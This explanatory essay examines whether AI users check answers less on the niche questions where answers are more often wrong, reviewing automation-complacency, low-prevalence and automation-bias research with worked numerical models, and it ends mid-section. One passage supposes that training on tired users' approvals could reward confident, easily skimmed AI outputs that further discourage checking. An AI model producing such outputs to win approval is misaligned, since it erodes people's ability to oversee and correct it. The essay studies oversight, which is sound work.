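# Do people check AI answers less where the answers are more often wrong?

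## What the mismatch is and how to measure it

A mismatch arises when people check AI answers less in the areas where the answers are more often wrong. For example, a bookkeeper at a small firm starts using a chatbot to ask how to write a spreadsheet formula or when an ordinary tax return is due, and she looks up about half of the answers elsewhere before acting on them. A year later, she has seldom found a mistake and looks up only about one answer in five. But her questions are now more obscure, such as how a treaty between two small countries taxes a lump-sum pension payment, or how to book a grant from a scheme that closed decades ago. Even if the chatbot has improved over the year, more of its errors may now reach her books.

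*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a similar tension in medicine, finance and law. Workers rely more on AI advice for harder tasks, even where the AI is less accurate, and they check it less when tasks are complex or time is short, which is when failures are most likely. The paper bases this description on findings from separate earlier studies. Its own mathematical model covers a single task at a single moment, so it cannot show the effect of growing familiarity over a year.

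### The terms

Checking, or verification, is any act meant to find out whether an AI output is right, such as opening a source, recomputing a total or running a test. The checking rate is the share of outputs that a person checks. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs, among those checked, that the check exposes. An undetected error is a wrong output that the person accepts, either without checking it or after a check that missed the error. Counting undetected errors requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the user's opinion. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation. An independent auditor looks for defects in the finished work without knowing whether AI was used.

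Tenure is how long a person has used a product, or how many sessions they have had with it. Their query mix is the share of each kind of question or task they bring to it. A niche query is about a subject people rarely write about, so a model's training text contains little about it. A query can be niche without being hard, such as one about the opening hours of a village museum, or hard without being niche, such as a long calculation in a textbook subject.

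Trust is a person's expectation that the system will be right, and reliance is acting on its output. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching behaviour, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect what people do. A bookkeeper may use an answer she doubts when a tax return is due that day, or check one she fully believes because her firm requires it. A survey that finds rising trust is therefore weak evidence that people are checking less.

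Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting or needlessly rechecking right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that researchers can't distinguish either from good judgement if they record only how often people agree with the AI. Someone who agrees with everything a very accurate system says will score well without telling right answers from wrong ones. The review also finds that researchers have not settled on common measures, which makes results hard to compare across experiments.

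Two older terms come from research on people who work with automated equipment and decision aids. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant. Automation bias is favouring an automated recommendation over other available evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Complacency is defined relative to the system's failures, so someone who checks less because a system now fails less has not necessarily become complacent. Whether a given check is worth the effort is a separate question from whether people make it.

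### Three claims in one hypothesis

The bookkeeper's story contains three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- People check a smaller share of AI outputs as their tenure grows.
- Their query mix shifts towards harder or more specialised questions.
- AI systems err more often on those questions than on routine ones.

A shift in the mix of questions would do no harm by itself if the error rate were the same for every kind of question. A fall in checking would let more errors through even if the mix stayed the same, though fewer than if both changed. A mismatch could also exist without any change over time, if a user checked too little on niche questions from the first day.

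An AI system's error rate can differ by kind of task, which is easy to miss when a single accuracy figure describes the system. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), a comparison of AI models on workflows in regulated firms, one model scored 0.927 across all workflows but 0.319 on reconciliation, the task of finding whether a financial statement matches the records and by how much it is out. A firm that bought this model for its average score and then gave it more reconciliation work would be wrong to trust it on most of that work.

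### Counting undetected errors

For one kind of query, the share of outputs that end as undetected errors is the error rate multiplied by the chance that no check exposes the fault. Lijo uses this form. With several kinds of query, the shares add up:

undetected errors = Σ (share of queries) × (error rate) × (1 − checking rate × detection rate)

The sum has one term for each kind of query, and each kind has its own four numbers. Auditors of American companies use a related idea. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the US regulator of company audits, the risk of a wrong audit opinion depends on the risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. When a misstatement is more likely, the auditor must reduce the risk of missing it.

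Suppose the bookkeeper asks 100 queries and catches every error in the answers she checks, a detection rate of 100%. At first, 80 queries are routine, with 2% of answers wrong, and 20 are niche, with 20% wrong. That makes 1.6 routine errors and 4 niche ones. She checks half of each kind of answer, so she misses 2.8 errors. A year later, 50 of every 100 queries are routine and 50 are niche, which at the same error rates makes 1 routine error and 10 niche ones. She now checks a fifth of each kind, so she misses 8.8 errors. These numbers are invented for illustration.

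| Per 100 queries | Routine / niche | Checks | Wrong answers | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 / 20 | 50, spread evenly | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Only checking falls | 80 / 20 | 20, spread evenly | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Only the mix shifts | 50 / 50 | 50, spread evenly | 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Both change | 50 / 50 | 20, spread evenly | 11.0 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Both change, error rates halved | 50 / 50 | 20, spread evenly | 5.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
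| Both change, all checks on niche queries | 50 / 50 | 20, all niche | 11.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The fall in checking alone raises undetected errors by a factor of 1.6, and the shift in mix alone raises them by a factor of nearly 2. These effects multiply, so together they raise undetected errors by a factor of about 3.1. But the bookkeeper finds fewer errors than before, 2.2 per 100 queries instead of 2.8. The chatbot therefore seems slightly more reliable to her, even though the share of its answers to her that are wrong has almost doubled.

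Halving both of the model's error rates would only partly reverse the increase, bringing the later figure down to 4.4, still more than 50% above the 2.8 at the start. Average accuracy on her own questions would then be 94.5%, against 94.4% in the first weeks. Someone who tracked only that average would miss the large improvement that a fixed set of test questions would show. Both error rates would have to fall by about two thirds to bring the figure back to 2.8 without any change in her habits.

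### How much people check, and where

The last row of the table has the same 20 checks as the row for both changes, but she spends them all on niche queries, and undetected errors fall from 8.8 to 7.0. A short identity separates the amount of checking from its placement. When every check succeeds,

share of errors caught = average checking rate + (covariance of error rate and checking rate) ÷ (average error rate)

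The averages and the covariance are taken over all queries, so common kinds of query count for more than rare ones. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. To derive the identity, we write the share of errors caught as the average of error rate times checking rate, divided by the average error rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so dividing by the average error rate gives the identity. The Price equation in evolutionary biology uses the same algebra. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) derives it with fitness in place of the error rate and an inherited trait in place of the checking rate.

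A person who checks a fifth of her outputs without regard to risk catches a fifth of the errors. She catches more if she favours risky outputs and less if she favours safe ones. With the later query mix, 20 checks catch 36% of the errors if they are all on niche queries, but under 4% if they are all on routine queries.

The bookkeeper in the example spreads her checks evenly within each period, so the covariance is zero in each period, but it is negative over the whole year. Across 100 early queries and 100 later ones, she checks 35% of the answers but catches only 30% of the errors, because she did most of her checking when there were fewer errors to find. So a person can check less where answers are more often wrong without favouring easy questions over hard ones at any point.

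The identity also explains why confidence-based routing is appealing. This method sends outputs to human review when the system's estimated chance of being right is low. With the later query mix, returning to the original 2.8 undetected errors would take about 75 checks per 100 queries if she spread them evenly, and 41 if she put them all on niche queries. That reduction depends on someone being able to identify the niche queries, and on checks working as well on them as on other queries.

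Checks may well miss some errors. If they do, the checking rate in the identity must be replaced by the checking rate multiplied by the detection rate. Suppose a check exposes every routine error but only 60% of niche errors, perhaps because good sources on niche subjects are scarce. Moving all 20 checks to niche queries then lowers undetected errors from 9.6 to 8.6, a smaller gain than if checks exposed every error. Huang and colleagues make a related assumption in one version of their model, where a given amount of checking effort is three times as burdensome on the hardest task as on the easiest. Detection also depends on how long a check lasts. In Lijo's model, if a fault takes five minutes to find on average, a five-minute check exposes 63% of faults and a ten-minute check exposes 86%. Two people with the same checking rate can therefore miss quite different numbers of errors.

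Even with varying detection rates, the formula assumes that every detected error is repaired and that checking a right answer does no damage. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) drops both assumptions for automatic checks inside AI agents. It adds a fix rate, a false-alarm rate and a breakage rate, which is the chance that a mistaken correction spoils a right answer. Checking then helps only if it repairs more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. If a check detects 90% of errors, repairs 90% of those, wrongly flags 5% of right answers and breaks 40% of the ones it wrongly flags, its effect depends on how often the answers are wrong. On routine answers that are wrong 2% of the time, it repairs about 1.6 per hundred and breaks about 2.0, so it does slight harm. On niche answers that are wrong 20% of the time, it repairs about 16 per hundred and breaks 1.6.

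### What a direct test would need

A direct test would follow the same people over time and record, for each query, how difficult it was, whether and how the person checked the answer, and whether the answer was right. Researchers can measure each of these separately, but combining the results afterwards is risky. In one hypothetical population, half the users cut their checking as the bookkeeper did and keep asking their old questions, while the other half keep checking and move to niche questions. On average, 5.0 errors per 100 queries go uncaught. In a second population, half the users make both changes and the rest make neither. The average checking rate and query mix are the same as in the first, but 5.8 errors per 100 queries go uncaught. Researchers who studied checking and query mix separately could not tell these two populations apart.

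Comparing long-standing users with new ones is easier than following the same people over time, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) makes this comparison for its Claude models. But the two groups may have differed from the start. Early adopters may always have asked harder questions, and people who kept running into errors may have left. Following the same people removes much of this problem, provided that researchers also track those who quit.

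Question difficulty needs to be rated by someone who does not know whether the AI answered correctly. Otherwise "hard" comes to mean "wrong", and errors cluster in hard questions by definition. Researchers can then use the ratings to compare checking within each kind of question, which matters because the overall checking rate can mislead in either direction. If a user always checks 60% of routine answers and 20% of niche ones, her overall rate falls from 52% to 40% when her mix of routine and niche questions moves from 80/20 to 50/50, even though her habits have not changed. If another user with the same change in mix cut her checking by a third on both kinds, from 30% to 20% on routine answers and from 90% to 60% on niche ones, her overall rate would fall by only two points, from 42% to 40%. AI companies also replace their models several times a year, so researchers would have to put a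 fixed set of questions to each version to separate changes in the model from changes in what people ask.

Checks are hard to record. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) combines logs of people's searches and the links they followed with the time they took and their own reports of which sources they used. This works fairly well in a laboratory. In ordinary use, much of the checking leaves no trace with the AI provider. A bookkeeper, for example, may phone a colleague or open a reference book. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* tracks how skilfully people work with AI, but the company could observe only 11 of the 24 behaviours in its own products because the other 13 took place outside the chat. A provider's logs alone could therefore suggest that people are checking less when they have only started checking elsewhere.

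Researchers also need to know whether the unchecked answers were right. Medical researchers call the error that comes from relying only on checked cases verification bias, and Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example. A scan flags 100 of 500 patients. Biopsies of 75 flagged patients find disease in 50, while biopsies of only 40 of the other 400 find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan catches 91% of disease. Scaling each group's results up to its full size lowers the estimate to 57%. But that estimate depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found 2 diseased patients instead of 5, it would be 77%, and with 1 it would be 87%. A study of AI users has the same problem if errors are recorded only when someone checks, so independent graders would have to examine a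 fairly large random sample of the answers that people accepted without checking.

Researchers can measure the detection rate with seeded errors, which are known faults planted among real outputs. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers, logged participants' clicks, copying and window switches, and looked for the misinformation in their final submissions. The logs matter because the final answer alone cannot show whether someone weighed an output and misjudged it or just pasted it in. Each session lasted about an hour and a half, so the design would have to run for months to measure any effect of tenure.

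It would also need many planted cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates the precision of a test with 100 wrong and 100 clean cases, using a standard measure of how well a reviewer separates the two. If a reviewer detects half the errors and raises false alarms on 5% of clean cases, the uncertainty in that measure allows for a detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 69% at the same false-alarm rate. The result also holds only for errors like the planted ones, since a reviewer who reliably spots a wrong date may still miss a misread treaty.

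## The case that trust crowds out checking

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued since the early 1980s that reliable automation makes people worse at catching its failures. They argue that people check a system less often as they come to trust it, and that people also lose practice at the work itself, so they are worse at recognising a fault when they do check.

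### What automation leaves to people

The classic statement of this case is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the human operator to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner again. Taking over is harder still because the process is probably already going wrong.

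Knowledge fades too, because people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the state of the process, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm can't do that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

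Monitoring is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone must notice when an alarm fails, and Bainbridge expected operators to monitor poorly any system that had run acceptably for a long time. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, she cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

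### Attention moves to other tasks

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of skill and vigilance. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people monitor automation. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

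After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. This complacency appeared only when other work competed for their attention. When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The experiment therefore does not show that people stop watching whatever they trust. It compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and some of the people with a steady routine had an unreliable one.

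Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes complacency to competition for attention between automated and manual tasks. In their account, a complacent operator has moved her attention from the automated task to the tasks she does by hand. Looking away usually has no bad consequences, so she checks the automated display less and less often.

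They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. That makes sense if the problem is attention. Expertise helps a pilot recognise a fault she is looking at, but it does not make her look, and after thousands of uneventful hours she may have come to believe that looking is unnecessary. Some researchers reply that a pilot who seldom looks at a reliable system may be dividing her time sensibly.

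### Rare errors are easy to miss

Even someone who examines every item tends to miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in airport screeners and in drivers looking for hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to reduce.

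Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in their daily work, according to the news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, and a much smaller share in the test session. The difficulty of the images cannot explain the gap, because the images were the same, but a test session differs from a working day in other ways.

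One possible cause is that attention drifts when there is little to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among letter Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This conclusion depends on a statistical model, because the researchers could not control when people's minds wandered. It does fit Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention.

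With an AI system that is nearly always right, the low-prevalence effect would make users miss a larger share of errors even if they checked as often as before. Its effect on niche questions is less clear. Errors are more common there, which should make them easier to catch if the user expects more of them. But people may also adjust to how common each type of error is. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A bookkeeper who has caught many arithmetic slips but never an invented tax exemption might therefore miss such an exemption even in an answer she checks.

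### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

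| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much the trust built by those suggestions contributed to the errors.

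*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, used a real chatbot. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

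Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. These averages include the three cases without errors and physicians who never consulted the chatbot. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it. Reading a wrong recommendation therefore probably hurt physicians' performance more than the averages suggest.

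The trial is good evidence that training physicians and letting them choose whether to use AI do not prevent overreliance. It is weaker evidence that trust crowds out checking, because it lasted a single session and a physician could have examined a wrong recommendation carefully and still found it convincing. It also had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but gives little indication of how they would have done alone.

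### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To find out whether trust reduces effort, researchers need to vary how good the AI is and record what people do. Dell'Acqua did both in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which begins with a mathematical model. Suppose a recruiter can either follow the AI's recommendation or study the application closely. Close study always gives the right answer, but she considers the effort as bad as a 20% risk of a wrong decision. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she studies every application and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, studying is no longer worth the effort, so she follows the AI and is wrong 15% of the time.

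The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the strength of the AI's signal varies from case to case, and decisions are perfect when the AI is either useless or perfect, and worse when it is anything in between. The recruiter is better off with the 85% AI because the effort she saves matters more to her than the accuracy she loses, but her employer is left with worse decisions.

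Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so each judgement had a right answer, and he paid a bonus for accuracy. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without an AI or with one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or nearly perfect, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback. The results below cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures for the AI groups are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

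| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent over 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in clicks could easily be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters without any AI. The experiment therefore shows that people work harder when they know their AI is weak, but not that a good AI makes them work less than they would without one.

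The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The share of correct decisions was almost the same with the 75% and 85% AI. On a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% AI did better by about 0.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. He points out that recruiters who always followed the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time. He also notes that one group read that their AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have mattered more than the numbers. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

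The averages also give a rough estimate of how many wrong recommendations recruiters accepted. The percentage of decisions that were correct, minus the percentage that followed the AI, equals the percentage in which recruiters rejected a wrong recommendation minus the percentage in which they accepted one. For the 85% AI, this difference is about 0.5 points. Since 15 in 100 recommendations were wrong, recruiters must have accepted about 7 of those and rejected about 8. For the 75% AI, the difference is about 22 points, so they accepted about 1 of the 25 wrong recommendations. But they also rejected about 23 right recommendations per 100 decisions, compared with 18 for the 85% AI.

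On this estimate, a weaker AI led to much less overreliance and somewhat more underreliance, and the two roughly cancelled out. But the estimate is crude, and accepting just 1 wrong recommendation in 25 seems too good for people who misjudged 28% of candidates without AI.

Familiarity with AI had apparently not made recruiters careless. With the 75% AI, those who said they had used AI for hiring before spent 16 seconds longer per application than similar recruiters without AI, while the rest spent 7 seconds longer. But the extra time that recruiters spent with the 75% AI fell from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the main task to 7.8 in the second. Accuracy did not fall, so they may have been getting quicker at the work as well as tired.

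### The argument about agents

The AI Institute at Harvard Business School recently revisited the recruiter experiment to ask what happens to human attention when AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) develop this worry more fully in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Someone who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, actions and results faster than she can read them, and it keeps asking for permission, so she may start to approve its requests without much thought. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice at it. She also knows less about how the current job has gone, which makes the next request harder to judge.

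Most of this is Bainbridge's argument applied to a new kind of operator. But Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely too much on AI especially when they work slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. This would make the mismatch worse, because a user who moved to less familiar questions would become less able to judge the answers just as the answers became less reliable.

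Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that goes beyond the older research. Developers often use people's reactions to train AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage later users to check even less. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. This answer is reasonable for agents, but it is weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions, because the chatbot, like a search engine, gives the user something to evaluate.

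Much of the paper's evidence is indirect. It includes users' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, neither of which measures how many errors people miss. The paper also suggests watching for a fall in how often users disagree with an agent, but disagreement would also fall if the agent improved. It proposes planting known errors too, which could help show whether users are checking less or the agent has improved.

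### From cockpits to chatbots

People in the flight simulator watched one task and could not influence how often it had faults. A radiologist in a screening service reads whatever mammograms come in. A chatbot user chooses her next question, so trust can affect what she asks as well as how much she checks. In Bainbridge's plants, the machine did the routine work and people dealt with the unusual cases. The bookkeeper can give the chatbot the unusual cases too, but then she has to approve answers she might not be able to work out herself. Her freedom to choose may also protect her, because she can take a question elsewhere if she doubts the chatbot can answer it.

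Much then depends on whether trust spreads from one subject to another. People in the simulator learned about the automation from the same task on which it later failed, while the bookkeeper learns about the chatbot mostly from routine answers. If she forms a separate expectation for each kind of question, she can trust its spreadsheet formulas and still check its answers about a treaty. But if she has one expectation for the whole product, she will trust its answers about the treaty more because its formulas were right. These experiments can't show which is more common, because the researchers chose the cases.

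Parasuraman and Manzey's point about competing tasks applies better to chatbots than Bainbridge's point about vigilance. A chatbot user doesn't have to watch for a fault for half an hour. She gets the answer when she wants it and usually reads it. But opening a source or redoing a calculation is extra work that competes with the job she wanted the answer for. This resembles the part of the simulator experiment in which complacency appeared. An agent that runs in the background while its user does something else resembles it even more.

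Errors may also be harder to see in a chatbot's answers. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but a wrong answer about a treaty can look just like a right one. This matters because, in Parasuraman and Manzey's account, an operator who notices a failure trusts the automation less and turns her attention back to the automated task. The 1993 experiment fits this account, since spells of poor performance may have kept reminding people that the routine could miss things. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that handing control back to the operator from time to time can also prevent complacency.

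Chatbot users notice errors largely by checking answers. The bookkeeper at first caught about one error in every 36 queries. With her later mix of queries, 11% of the answers were wrong, but if she checked only 5% of them, she would catch about one error in every 180 queries.

A simple model with invented numbers shows when checking would recover. Suppose each answer lowers her checking rate by 1% of its current level, and each error she catches raises it by 10 percentage points. The average change per answer is then

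change in checking rate = checking rate × (0.1 × error rate × detection rate − 0.01)

A user's checking grows when she finds errors in more than 10% of the answers she checks, and fades when she finds them in fewer. Suppose first that she has a separate checking habit for each kind of question and that her checks catch every error. Her checking fades on routine answers, 2% of which are wrong, and grows on niche answers, 20% of which are wrong, so she ends up checking more where errors are more common.

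Now suppose she has the same checking habit for all questions. With her early query mix, 5.6% of answers are wrong, so she checks less and less, even on niche answers. With her later mix, 11% are wrong, which is just enough for her checking to increase again if her checks catch every error. But if they catch only 60% of niche errors, her checks find an error 7% of the time on average, and her checking keeps declining even though 11% of answers are wrong.

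People discover some errors without checking, such as when a tax office rejects their return. But that may take months, and by then they may have acted on many more wrong answers.

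## The case that checking less is sensible or only changes form

The argument that trust replaces checking has two main replies. The first is that checking takes time, so people should spend less time checking a system that is seldom wrong. The second is that experienced users still check, but they look at the plan, the result and any warning signs instead of going through every step.

### When a check is worth making

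A check is worth making when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs:

believed error rate × detection rate × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong answer creates 30 minutes of repair work for the bookkeeper, and a check takes 1 minute and exposes every error. She should then check any answer that has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong. If 2% of routine answers and 20% of niche answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.6 minutes on a routine answer and 6 minutes on a niche one, so she should check only the niche answers. If a better model brought the error rate on all her questions down to 2%, she would be right to stop checking.

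Someone who followed this rule and knew the error rates would check more where answers are more often wrong. With her later mix of questions, half routine and half niche, the bookkeeper would check all 50 niche answers in every 100 and miss only one error. Her habits in the first weeks were poor by this standard too, because she made 40 of her 50 checks on routine answers that were not worth checking and left half of the niche answers unchecked.

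But the rule can also justify skipping checks where errors are common. If a check on a treaty answer took 10 minutes and caught only 60% of errors, it would save 3.6 minutes on average, less than it takes, even though a fifth of the answers are wrong. Without checking, she would lose an average of 6 minutes per answer to errors, so she should ask the chatbot such questions only if it saves her more time than that.

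The stakes matter as much as the error rate. If a wrong treaty answer would take 50 hours to fix, a one-minute check that catches every error is worth making if the chance of an error is above 1 in 3,000.

### How often a monitor should look

If some checks are not worth making, a missed fault does not prove that anyone was careless. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who objected that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought poor system design might be at fault instead.

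They argue that researchers cannot infer complacency from missed faults without a standard for how often someone should look at a display. Suppose a person is watching several displays, and her other work is important enough that she should look at one of them only once every 20 seconds. If each fault shows on that display for 10 seconds, she will miss half of them even if she follows this schedule perfectly. To call her complacent, a researcher would have to show that she looked less often than she should have. The 1993 flight-simulator experiment is open to this objection because its researchers inferred complacency from the failures that people missed.

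*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* offers a standard of this kind for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model scores each way of dividing attention and looks for the most efficient. The best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was, so a more reliable system does not always warrant less checking. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that complacency caused their poor performance.

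Aerossurance also describes a 2012 proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to replace the label "complacency" with two possible explanations. Either the person did not perceive the risk, or she perceived it and accepted it. In the economic rule, someone who doesn't perceive the risk underestimates the error rate, and better information might help her. Someone who accepts the risk may estimate the error rate correctly but think the loss is small, perhaps because it falls mostly on somebody else.

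### When the worker and the firm want different things

Huang and colleagues model a worker who bears only part of the loss from an error. She can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. If she delegates it, she chooses how much effort to put into checking, and if she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. The task succeeds if she does it correctly by hand, if the AI does it correctly, or if she catches the AI's error and then gets the task right.

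The worker and the firm both want the task to succeed, and the worker also wants to spend as little effort as possible. The firm has more at stake in the result and loses less from her effort than she does. In the paper's main example, success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the firm, and each point of her effort lowers the firm's payoff by only 0.3 points. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI 65% of the time.

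Once she has delegated a task, the value of checking it is

AI error rate × detection rate × (value of success × her own success rate − cost of redoing the task) − cost of checking

This is the economic rule with two corrections. Catching an error helps a worker only if she can then get the task right, and redoing the task takes work. She checks as much as gives her the greatest benefit after subtracting the effort of checking and redoing. The firm would generally want her to check more, because it gains more than she does from each error she catches and bears less of the burden.

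The worker compares whole ways of working, so when doing a task by hand and delegating it are worth almost the same to her, a slight change in her skill or in the AI can make her switch completely. The table uses the paper's numbers for a worker who spends one point of effort to do a task by hand.

| Way of working | Success rate | Worth to worker | Worth to firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
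| AI with 65% accuracy, no checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI with 65% accuracy, worker just good enough at checking to switch | 74% | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| AI with 70% accuracy, no checking | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

With the 65% AI, a worker who is poor at checking does everything by hand. If her checking skill rises just past the switching point, she delegates everything to the AI and puts about three quarters of the maximum effort into checking, which catches 35% of the AI's errors. This small gain in skill leaves her firm slightly worse off.

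A more accurate AI can make the firm's results worse. If the worker remains poor at checking, she works by hand until the AI's accuracy reaches about 68%, then delegates everything without checking. With the 70% AI, this is a good choice for her, but the firm's tasks succeed less often than before. If she wrongly believes that the 65% AI is right 70% of the time, she also delegates everything unchecked, and both she and the firm are worse off.

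Among workers who already delegate everything, checking effort rises smoothly from zero as their skill improves. But this depends on the first bit of checking being easy and useful. When Huang and colleagues instead assume that light checking finds almost nothing, or that starting to check takes a lot of effort, workers jump from no checking to a substantial amount. Many real checks seem to be like this, since it takes time to find and open a source before learning anything from it.

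In another version of the model, tasks differ in difficulty. A task that is harder for the AI is also harder for the worker, and it takes more effort to check and redo. The next table shows the results for a worker who is moderately efficient, is fairly good at checking, and would always rather delegate than work by hand.

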